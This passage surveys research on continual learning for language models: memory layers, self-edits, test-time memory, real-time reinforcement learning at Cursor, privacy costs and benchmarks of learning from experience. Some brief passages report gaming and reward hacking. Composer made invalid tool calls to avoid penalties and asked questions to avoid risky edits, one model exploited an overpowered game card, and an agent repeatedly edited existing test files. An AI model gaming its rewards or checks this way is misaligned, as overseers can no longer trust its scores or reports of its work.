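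For better isolation, a model needs both separate places to store new material and a rule that keeps training from changing the shared weights. Adding a third weight to the two-weight model shows why. The new weight starts at 0, and its input is 1 in task B and 0 in task A. If training may change only this weight, it rises to 2, and the model gets both tasks right. If training may also change w₁, the two weights share the correction and each rises by 1. The model still gets task B right, but its output on task A becomes 3.

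Lin and colleagues' method, sparse memory fine-tuning, provides both. They replaced one feed-forward layer in a model of 1.3 billion weights with a memory layer of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses the slot, and a value, which the slot contributes to the output. For each token, the layer runs four separate searches, each of which finds the 32 slots whose keys match best, and combines the values of those slots.

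Before updating the model on a batch of text, the method scores every slot the batch used:

score = (c / C) × ln((N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here c is the number of times the batch used this slot, and C is the number of times it used any slot. N is the number of background batches, which are drawn from ordinary pretraining text, and n is the number of those that used the slot. N was 1,000. Suppose a batch uses slots 10,000 times in total. A slot it used 50 times that appears in 9 background batches scores 0.023. A slot it used 200 times that appears in 999 background batches scores only 0.00002. The second slot probably does something general, such as helping with grammar. The method then changes the values of only the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main experiment.

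Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with each fact paraphrased many times. They then measured how much its score had fallen on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions:

| Method | Fall in score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. The comparison uses each method's best training algorithm, but sparse fine-tuning also forgot less than the other two methods when all three used the same one. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot the batch had used, the model forgot more, as expected from the example with three weights.

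Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval already handles new facts well. They hope their method will help agents get better at coding or reasoning, where it is harder to know what to retrieve, but they have not tested this. Baseten doubts that it will, because sparse updates work best when knowledge is separable, whereas a network generalises by reusing the same features in many contexts.

Most released models have no memory layers. Goyal and colleagues added three to a model with half a billion weights. This damaged the model until they trained the new layers on general conversations. The model then learned trivia quickly and mostly kept its other abilities, whereas full fine-tuning made it worse at school mathematics. They also tried another rule for choosing memory slots, which preserved old knowledge slightly less well on one set of questions but helped on another.

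### Models that write their own training data

Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning works better when the training text spells out what follows from a set of facts. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) train a model to write such text for itself. Their method, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. A program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit with LoRA, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The outer loop compares several self-edits for each passage and trains the model to write more self-edits like the one that led to the best answers.

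Accuracy on these questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's self-edits were also slightly more useful as training data than text written by GPT-4.1. The outer loop needs questions with known answers, which a developer could prepare in advance. The model could then write self-edits for new documents without needing such questions. But each test covered a single passage, so the scores do not show how much of that passage the model would retain after learning a hundred more.

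In another experiment, a model with one billion weights had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. Its self-edits specified how to vary the examples and how fast to train on them. After practice in writing self-edits, the model succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before. The attempts covered eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because suitable fine-tuning could solve them.

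SEAL's developers still choose the form of the self-edit by writing a template for the model to complete. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model writes the template too.

### Layers that learn while they read

Other designs give a model some weights that keep changing during use. Titans, a Google Research design from the end of 2024, includes a small memory network that trains on the text the model is reading. From each piece of text, the model produces a key and a value, and the memory network tries to predict the value from the key. Its error gives a gradient g, which shows how each memory weight should change. The update is roughly

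s ← b × s − c × g
m ← (1 − a) × m + s

where m stands for the memory weights and s for the current adjustment. The number c controls how strongly the network responds to an error, b carries some of the last adjustment forward, and a makes old memories fade. The model learns in its original training how to set all three. An invoice in a familiar layout would produce a small error and change little, while an unfamiliar one would leave a stronger trace.

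Titans solves the problem of finding a training signal by taking it from the text, but that signal rewards recall, not correctness. It would store the assistant's wrong entry as readily as a right one. The memory is also lost after the session unless the operator saves it.

According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a fine-tuned Titans model stayed above 90% accuracy on questions that combined facts scattered through a million tokens, though the largest version had only 760 million weights. In test-time training, a related method, an ordinary transformer with a limited attention window keeps predicting the next token and updating its weights as it reads. Baseten notes that this method makes the model worse at finding one detail in a long text, because the weights keep a compressed version of the text.

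The same researchers followed Titans with Nested Learning, which treats short-term and long-term memory as points on a scale of update speeds. Their design, Hope, chains together blocks, some updating after short stretches of text and others after much longer ones. In one experiment, they added such blocks to a Llama 3 model and had it learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from its context. The model lost much of the first language when it learned the second through ordinary in-context learning, but almost recovered its original performance with blocks at three speeds. Baseten objects that someone has to choose the number of speeds and their intervals by hand, though it says it doesn't know the work well. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights.

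### Learning from a user's reply

People who use an assistant often supply a training signal without meaning to. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts this signal from what follows each of an agent's actions, such as a user's reply or an error message. A language model judge scores the action +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, the judge also writes a short hint, such as "for this merchant, enter the amount due".

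The next step is to train the hint into the weights. A program adds the hint to the model's context and records the probabilities the model then gives to each word of the original answer and to a few alternatives. Further training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards these. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, although here the teacher and student are the same model with different contexts. If the figure 1,380 had a probability of 20% without the hint and 80% with it, the gap in log probability would be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. In the main experiment, the method would count this as 1, its upper limit, so that a single correction could not change the model too much.

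Wang and colleagues tested the method with another language model playing three users. A student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. They counted a preference as learned once the agent's first reply satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions. The table gives the average number of sessions this took over five trials.

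| Method | One agent for all three users | A separate agent for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates from rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Weight updates from rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Weight updates from hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memories) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memories) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Weight updates beat stored memories when the three users shared a model, but the methods tied when each user had a separate one. Hints alone were slowest, probably because many replies contain no correction. The preferences were very simple. For example, the teaching assistant was satisfied with any grading of at least 100 tokens, so a one-line note saved after the first complaint could have been enough. Mem0 and Cognee needed about 15 sessions, which suggests that they were poor at taking notes for this task, so the experiment shows little about what well-kept notes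 could do.

*HindSearch* (2026) adapts the idea to agents that search for information. It uses hints only after failed attempts and trains only on the words the agent wrote to choose its searches.

### Fast and slow learning

Complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995, holds that the brain learns with two systems. The hippocampus records particular events quickly, while the neocortex learns general structure slowly. In a gradual process called consolidation, the hippocampus replays its records so that the neocortex can learn from new events mixed with old ones. This avoids the problem in the two-weight example, where training on task B alone damaged task A. According to Jeong's summary of the modern theory in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (2026), both fast and slow learning are necessary.

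Fast-Slow Training, which Tiwari and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, uses text for fast learning and weights for slow learning. The method keeps a set of up to eight prompts. Another language model reads records of the system's attempts, works out why some failed and edits the prompts. For HoVer-hard, one edited prompt included advice to use exact Wikipedia titles and to add labels such as "(band)" to ambiguous names. The system then uses all the prompts on the next problems, and reinforcement learning updates the weights six times before the other model revises the prompts again.

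The main experiments used Qwen3 models with eight billion weights to compare the method with reinforcement learning alone. The tasks were predicting the output of code, competition mathematics and HoVer-hard. The ceilings below are the accuracies at which fitted learning curves level off.

| Task | Ceiling, weights only | Ceiling, fast and slow | Reduction in steps to match the best weights-only score |
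|---|---|---|---|
| Code output | 43.0% | 47.4% | 3.0 times fewer |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% | 1.4 times fewer |
| HoVer-hard | 17.3% | 25.0% | 3.0 times fewer |

These steps count training data, and improving the prompts requires extra attempts. With those included, the method still needed 51% fewer attempts on code and HoVer-hard, and 16% fewer on mathematics. Each step on code took about twice as long, however, so needing a third as many steps cut the total time by only about a third. (Reusing some attempts can reduce this further.)

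At the same level of performance, the weights drifted up to 70% less from the original model. This advantage did not appear in mathematics, where the starting model was worse at following instructions and got little from the prompts. The method also preserved plasticity, the ability to keep learning new tasks. After training on mathematics, the fast-slow model learned HoVer-hard almost as well as a fresh model did, while the model trained only through its weights failed completely.

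Tiwari and colleagues then trained both systems on HoVer, code output and physics in turn, for 200 steps each. Reinforcement learning alone raised the code score only from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the fast-slow system reached 39.8%. At the end, every method still scored between 44% and 46% on HoVer, the first task, so the methods differed in how well they learned the next task rather than in how much they forgot. Replay and a penalty on drift did not help with code, but rewriting the prompt once at the start of each task raised the final score to 34.2%. Most of the fast-slow system's advantage therefore came from having a good prompt when a new task began.

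The system also never completed the transfer that the theory of the brain describes, and part of what it learned stays permanently in the text of its prompt. On HoVer-hard it scored 21.2% with its trained weights and its prompt, 11.6% with the weights alone, and 10.6% with the prompt alone. When Tiwari and colleagues tried to distil the prompts into the weights without reinforcement learning, performance levelled off well below that of the full method.

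All of these tasks had automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. In a smaller test where a language model graded answers to medical questions, the fast-slow system again learned faster, though the gains were smaller. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes MetaClaw as similarly combining a trainable model with a growing library of skills.

### Cartridges and trained latent memory

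A system can also store experience as numbers that are neither text nor part of the model's weights. When a transformer reads a document, it computes keys and values for each token and saves them in a cache, which grows with the length of the text. A Cartridge is a much smaller cache that stands in for the whole document. To make one, the model generates questions and answers about the document, and a training program adjusts the numbers in the Cartridge, but not the model's weights, until the model responds much as it would with the full text in its context.

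Baseten cites a 2019 paper that showed a trained cache is mathematically close to a feed-forward layer. The keys act like the layer's input weights, and the values like its output weights. A Cartridge is therefore like a set of extra weights that an operator can load and unload. But each Cartridge has to be trained, and there is no established way to merge Cartridges into the model itself.

Jeong tested six designs for memories of this kind that grow during conversation, using Flan-T5-XL, a model with about three billion weights, which stayed frozen. Jeong trained small added modules to write to a bank of numbers and read from it, then froze those too, so that only the bank changed during use. Jeong then tested whether the model could recall facts from earlier sessions of long conversations without a transcript. A model without the bank scores zero by design. Three of the six designs failed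 with a small bank, but all six recalled something with a bank ten times larger. The best design differed between the two sizes. This pilot study used one model and one dataset, so it shows only that such a memory is possible.

In both methods, the stored numbers take up less space in the context than the text would. But the bookkeeper could not read a Cartridge to check whether it had the right rule for the timber merchant, or correct the rule by editing a line.

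### Weight updates in actual use

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains Composer, its large language model for coding, on data from customers' use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if its scores have not dropped significantly.

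The speed matters because the rewards should be for the behavior of the version being trained. A reward for what an older version did may no longer be a good guide. Each reward is also noisy, so the method needs a lot of data, which a company with many users has.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they were measured on real work, unlike most of the results above.

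Composer learned to exploit its training signal at least twice. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. The rewards also depended partly on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The rate of edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, so that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report", but this is true only when the cheating changes something Cursor measures.

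Cursor had already used the approach on Tab, its tool for completing code as people type. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, that cycle took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Continual learning is easier for manufacturers because their models do much narrower work. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June 2026) reported that MVTec had developed a continual learning feature that adapts its image recognition software to changes on a production line. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch data from 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without keeping all the old sensor data. Cost-related measures were more than 40% lower than with other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning.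 Neither case involves a language model, but both fit Baseten's claim that continual learning is easier in a narrow field.

### Separate weights for each user

Everyone who uses a given version of Composer gets the same weights. In March 2026 Cursor was still only exploring versions for particular organisations. A personal assistant that learned by changing its weights would need a version for each person. If one bookkeeper's suppliers write dates with the month first and another's write the day first, a shared model can't read both sets of dates correctly unless something in its context shows which bookkeeper the invoice belongs to.

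Serving a model takes more computer time when each user has a private copy of the weights. To produce each token, a computer has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can use one reading for many users at once if they share the same weights. Suppose the weights take up 8 gigabytes and the computer reads 3,200 gigabytes a second. One reading takes 2.5 milliseconds and can produce a token for each of 32 users. If each user has a different copy, the computer needs 32 readings, which take 80 milliseconds.

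Storing a separate copy of the weights for each customer adds to the cost. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a full copy takes about a terabyte, so copies for 10,000 customers would take more than 10,000 terabytes.

LoRA makes both problems much smaller. If each user's addition is 1% of the size of the 8-gigabyte model, 32 of them take up about 2.6 gigabytes, and everyone can still share the original weights. Titans falls between LoRA and a complete private model, since only its memory network differs between users. Hope is harder to serve because almost all of its weights can change. A provider would therefore have to give up complete private models for every user before it had to give up private learning in general.

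Wang and colleagues got their best results when three users shared a model, and each benefited from training on the others' conversations. This pooling puts privacy at risk. In an office, the conversations could include salaries or a client's debts, and a model trained on them might repeat those details to someone else. Giving each user separate weights avoids this, but each model then has much less to learn from. Even a private model may need a store of old conversations for replay, which has to be protected as carefully as the originals.

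Deletion is simplest when everything a system learned about a user is in a separate addition to the model, because the operator can delete the whole addition. Removing a single fact is harder, even in Lin and colleagues' memory layer, where one fact typically involved between 100 and 500 slots and later facts may have changed some of the same ones. Restoring those slots to their earlier values would also erase whatever else the model had since stored there.

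The surest way to remove unwanted data from shared weights is to return to a version from before the data was used and repeat the later training without it. A model updated every five hours goes through 144 updates in 30 days, so a request to delete something from the first day could mean repeating all of them. Even that might not remove every trace, because the later training data came from users talking to versions that had already learned from the deleted material and may have repeated it in their answers.

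## Whether systems with memory improve with experience

An operator can give an agent notes, a longer context or regular weight updates and still not know whether it is getting better at its work. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant enters 85% of invoices correctly in September and 92% in October. It may have learned from September's mistakes, but October's invoices may have been simpler, or the provider may have switched to a stronger model. To find out, the operator has to give October's invoices to a copy of the same assistant that has no record of September and compare the scores.

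### Why recall tests and ordinary benchmarks miss learning

Most benchmarks for agents start every task from a clean state, which erases whatever the agent learned on earlier tasks. A strong model can therefore get a high score without learning anything from one task to the next, and an agent that learns quickly gets no credit for it.

Memory benchmarks keep the earlier material but mostly ask the system to recall it. The assistant might correctly answer that the timber merchant prints the amount due on the last page, then still enter the subtotal from the first page. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning Bench* that other common tests are just as indirect. Researchers judge methods that compress a context by whether the model still behaves as if it had the full text, and some weight-update methods by how well they insert given facts. Neither test shows whether a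 system can discover something through its own work and then do later work better.

Putting tasks in sequence isn't enough to separate learning from skill. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels. When agents could revise a failed submission after feedback, the completion rate rose by a median of 5.3 points. This gain measures how well an agent uses a reviewer's comments on its current work. It doesn't show how a fresh agent would have done on the fourth level with the files from the first three.

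### Six tasks with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues built their benchmark so that experience should help. Each task is a series of problems that share hidden structure, which a model could not have learned from its training. The early problems have to reveal something useful for the later ones, and a system's starting score has to leave plenty of room for improvement. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that a system with memory should do better.

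| Task | Problems | What there is to learn | What changes midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a database | 40 | Where data is and how the tables encode it | A migration makes some of it out of date |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become active |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | How a project organises its code and tests | The agent moves to a second project |
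| Forecasting survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Which traits affect survival | Each new study records different variables |
| Playing poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed habits | The opponent changes four times |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of price | The agent sees a different store each year |

In the database task, the questions concern Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments. The agent gets no description of the ten tables. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question before it answers. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct answer after q queries earns

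r = 1 − q/15

The designers made the database awkward in ways that real databases often are. Column names are cryptic abbreviations. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. One product group has no table of attributes, and one column holds old average ratings for only some of the products.

In question 8, the agent has to count the verified electronics purchases. A fresh agent might need three queries to find the right table, identify the right column and count the entries, which would earn 0.80. If the agent remembers from earlier questions that the reviews are in the table g2_reviews and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, it needs only one query and earns 0.93.

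After question 20, the migration adds a column with updated prices for electronics products but leaves the old column in place, so the old price query still runs and returns a number without an error. The migration also adds the suffix "_legacy" to an attributes table's name, removes some of its rows and creates a new table to replace it. A fresh agent might look through the columns, find the new prices after five queries and earn 0.67, while the experienced agent goes straight to the old column and earns nothing.

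### The gain from experience

Asawa and colleagues run each system twice. The stateful run keeps everything from earlier problems, and the stateless run starts each problem fresh. On each problem, the gain is

gain = stateful reward − stateless reward

In the examples above, the gain is 0.13 on question 8 and −0.67 after the migration. Question difficulty and model quality affect both rewards, so the difference between the rewards isolates the effect of experience.

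The six tasks use different scales. To combine them, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

A system that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 out of 1 has a normalised gain of 0.20/0.80, or 25%, and a system that improves from 0.80 to 0.85 has the same gain. In the database task, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without, a normalised gain of 0.346/0.795, or 43.6%.

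The maximum score is sometimes out of reach. A perfect 1 on the database task would require answering every question without a query, but counting verified purchases, for example, requires one. If every question needs at least one query, the highest possible score is 0.933, and Claude Code's normalised gain is about 48%. A normalised gain of 25% therefore doesn't mean that a system missed three-quarters of what it could have learned.

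A system can also score well on this measure because it does very badly without memory. On the disease task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad has a normalised gain of about 16%, based on its published totals. Its forecasts were still worse than giving every group of patients the study's average survival rate, but they were even worse without the notepad.

### Full transcripts against memory systems

The simplest system in the comparison keeps the whole transcript in the model's context. Others let the model maintain a notepad, or use Mem0 or ACE. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves ten at a time, while ACE revises a playbook after every problem. Claude Code and Codex each ran one long conversation per task and summarised it when it grew too long. The table gives normalised gains from the paper's first version (June 2026) and from the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning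 Bench*, as it stood in late November.

| Model | System | Gain, paper | Gain, leaderboard | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full transcript | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full transcript | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
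| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems, but this holds only for some of the systems tested. It holds for ACE, which cost the most and gained little, and for the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. However, the notepad with Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 9.4% in the paper, compared with 6.2% for the same model with a full transcript. Mem0 tied with the full transcript on GPT-5.4 in the paper and was ahead on the leaderboard. The margins of error are also wide, at ±3.6 points for the leading system and ±9.1 for GPT-5.4 with a full transcript. These margins don't account for chance variation in the stateless runs, because each system had only one such run.

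Gains varied widely between tasks, with an average of 25.4%. The published totals imply that Sonnet 4.6 with a full transcript gained about 71% on sales, 23% to 25% on the database, radio and software tasks, 7% on the disease task and 3% on poker. Sales accounted for almost half of the sum of these gains.

Memory sometimes made performance much worse. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the poker game's standard unit of betting) over 120 hands without memory, but only 115 when it had a notepad to use as memory.

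In late November the leaderboard still had the original 12 systems and no model from the Claude Fable or GPT-6 families. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) adds results for Claude Opus 4.8, which gained 19.1% with its full history and 10.3% with Mem0. Although Opus 4.8 is newer than Sonnet 4.6, it did not do better on this measure, but a different team ran the test. The evidence on Fable and GPT-6 models comes from other benchmarks.

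*SCLATE* (2026) reports more favourable results for memory. It tested ten models in ten set-ups, and every set-up with memory beat the same agent without it. But no memory system was best for every model, and adding a memory system to an agent that already had its own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

### Stale beliefs and overreaction

Agents in Continual Learning Bench often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback that their answers were wrong. They also revised sound beliefs because of a single recent result.

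A furniture forecast shows how quickly this can happen. After scoring 0.945 out of 1, an agent concluded that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and it cut its forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years. Its score slipped to 0.936, and it then concluded that it had predicted too few. Its new forecast rose by about 16% a year, from 321 in 2036 to 580 in 2040. The forecast for 2039 went from 228 beds to 499 in a single round. The true growth rates were constant throughout.

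Another agent failed to use what it had already seen. In the fifteenth of the 20 disease problems, it had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the new data lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had included such variables, but the agent decided that the 28 groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same three numbers. Part of the difficulty is that this task gives no scores between problems, so the agent had no sign that its approach was failing.

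Asawa and colleagues separate these failures by dividing each system's gain into two parts. Plasticity is the gain from adapting within one phase of a task, such as the questions before the migration. Stability is the gain on the first problem of each phase, when the agent can use only older experience. Claude Code and the full-transcript systems mostly showed plasticity. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad showed the most stability but adapted less well to new information. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with a full transcript, showed almost no stability.

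The stability figures come from very few problems. The database task has two phases, and no system has any experience yet on question 1, so only question 21 tests what carries over.

### Longer histories

Keeping a full transcript works well for 40 questions but gets expensive over a longer job. If each question adds 2,000 tokens and the model reads the history once per question, it reads 1.56 million tokens of history over 40 questions. Over 400 questions it reads about 160 million, roughly 100 times as many for ten times the questions. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill without changing how it grows. For this reason, *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) disputes that keeping the full transcript is the best way to learn. It also argues that an average over a short run is a poor measure of how a system performs once it has settled in, so it measures the late part of a long run.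 It covers only one database, of Formula 1 results, and did not rerun Mem0 or ACE.

Long histories can reduce accuracy too. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on fixing up to 40 software issues in one session. With a context window of 200,000 tokens and summaries of older material, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as agents that started each issue fresh. With a million-token window, which kept almost the whole history, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower than the fresh agents, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower, and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower.

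### When the tasks are not built for learning

Continual Learning Bench is designed so that earlier problems always contain something useful for later ones, which ordinary work does not guarantee. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compare the two situations in *AGENTCL*, across coding, research and language tasks. Later tasks in their controlled sequences reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while the tasks in their naive sequences may have little in common.

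Memory designs differed clearly in plasticity on the controlled sequences but barely differed on the naive ones. On naive sequences and on separate held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. A design can therefore seem good at learning new lessons and still fail to ignore them when they don't apply. The agents in *Learning on the Job* likewise gained almost nothing until the same tasks were repeated.

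Froger and colleagues also tested agents on ordinary tasks, each of which an agent can solve without having seen the others. Besides the software issues, these included sequences of up to 20 personal-assistant tasks, such as searching a simulated phone's email and contacts. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about as accurate with their history as without it, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points. All three used 20% to 60% fewer output tokens with their history, because they had learned where things were and explored less.

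Some of that saving came from skipping checks. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then left it on disk for later tasks. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The fixed-limit scripts may have been used more often on harder tasks, so the limit may not account for the whole difference. On the software issues, DeepSeek v4 Pro edited existing test files 542 times when it worked through the issues in sequence and 56 times when it started each one fresh.

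Research tasks gave a similar result. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related machine learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through, agents that kept their history scored an average of 24 points out of 100 higher than copies without it. By the deadline, the lead was 1.2 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found good solutions sooner with their history, but their final solutions were slightly worse on average. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. If they hold up, experience helped mainly when agents had little time.

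Froger and colleagues suspected that agents manage their history badly because they are trained on isolated tasks. They trained Muse Glimmer-30B on groups of six assistant tasks that followed a long session, and rewarded its work on each task partly by how well the later ones went. They tested it on software issues, which had not been part of this training. It scored 6.0 points lower when it worked through the issues in sequence than when it started each one fresh. For the same model trained on isolated tasks, the drop was 21.9 points. The model trained on groups also resumed testing its work. Using experience well therefore seems to be partly a skill that developers can train before release, even if the weights never change afterwards.

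### Ten attempts at a board game

ARC Prize counts how many actions an agent needs to work out an unfamiliar game, so it measures learning within one attempt. EBR-bench, from the research group Epoch AI, measures whether an agent gets better from one attempt to the next. The agent plays the opening segment of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game that takes a person two to four hours per playthrough. The agent can keep notes and score up to 21 objectives.

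The first results came out in July, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Models played the game 10 or 30 times and did not improve. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, and a random player takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, which left them about half as many rounds per day as an expert. They also tried few of the possible decks, although most of their playthroughs were purely for practice.

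Epoch AI later introduced a stricter measure. It compares an agent's better score from the last two of ten playthroughs with its better score when it gets only two playthroughs in total:

learning score = best of last two, after eight for practice − best of two, with no practice

If an agent scores 12 and 14 after practice and 8 and 9 without it, its learning score is 14 − 9 = 5.

In July the learning scores were around zero or negative. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, by October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting and other leading models had gained two or three, so the title of the July report is out of date. But Epoch AI had dropped its runs of 18 playthroughs because the extra practice had little effect.

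A model can score high in this game without learning. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Epoch AI has since banned the card, which the best human player had also used. Even without it, leading models now average above the median of the 13 people who finished a trial of the game, and occasionally match the best of them. Part of the rise in scores comes from models playing better at the outset.

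An outside audit by Generality Labs found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Generality Labs suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether a model does this unprompted, so the scores may understate what models could achieve with a better scaffold. Scores also depend on when the scaffold compresses the context, and the effect differs between models. With compression at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of the context window, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

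### New domains and changing facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. With change in space, a system encounters new domains and has to keep its old abilities. With change in time, the task stays the same but the world changes, so the system has to replace some of what it knows. The study compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights.

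For change in space, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's prompt, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. It carried a single prompt through all three stages, and a system that kept a separate prompt for each could have avoided much of this loss. Self-distillation, which fine-tunes the weights while holding them close to the previous version, was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting level.

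To test change over time, the study used facts that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and facts that stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA did best on the changed facts, with 0.24 by the end, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation did badly this time because it keeps the model close to an earlier version, which was out of date. Its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Ordinary reinforcement learning struck the best balance, but its improvement over the untrained model averaged only 1.6 points.

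The ranking changed again on a task with a weak training signal, in which the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. Reinforcement learning got worse, probably because chance often decided which answers earned a reward. Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, though few later years were left to test by the end of the sequence.

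In the last setting, the agent's own actions changed its environment. For example, it might create an email label, rename it, and then have to use the new name. A playbook of lessons raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning also helped a smaller model. Both models still failed nearly every ten-step chain.

These results all come from small models that were not using extended reasoning, and a frontier model with a well-kept store of date-stamped facts might handle the Wikipedia changes easily. But the results suggest that a single score for "continual learning" can mislead, because a method that helps the bookkeeper move to a new kind of client may be the wrong one when a supplier changes its bank details.

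### Months of work, tacit skill and weight updates

The longest task in Continual Learning Bench consists of 120 hands of poker. *MetaClaw* (2026) includes a benchmark of 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, and *SCLATE* notes that the original version simulates the passing of time by putting dates in the prompts. Doubao's *EdgeBench* (2026) keeps agents on a single task for at least 12 hours, and some runs last more than 72. Months of real work would bring late complaints, staff changes and thousands of unreviewed notes. Longer tests cost more and are harder to check, and Asawa and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping theirs short.

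Most of what agents must learn in the benchmarks would fit in a sentence, such as the fact that electronics prices are in cents. Patel's editors also learned things they could not have put into words, which tasks with automatic scoring seldom require. The board game comes closest to requiring this. In July, Epoch AI gave agents all the advice that an experienced player could think of, and they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions helped more, so the quality of the first guide was at least part of the problem. The small gain is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed for Patel's claim that notes cannot pass on a skill.

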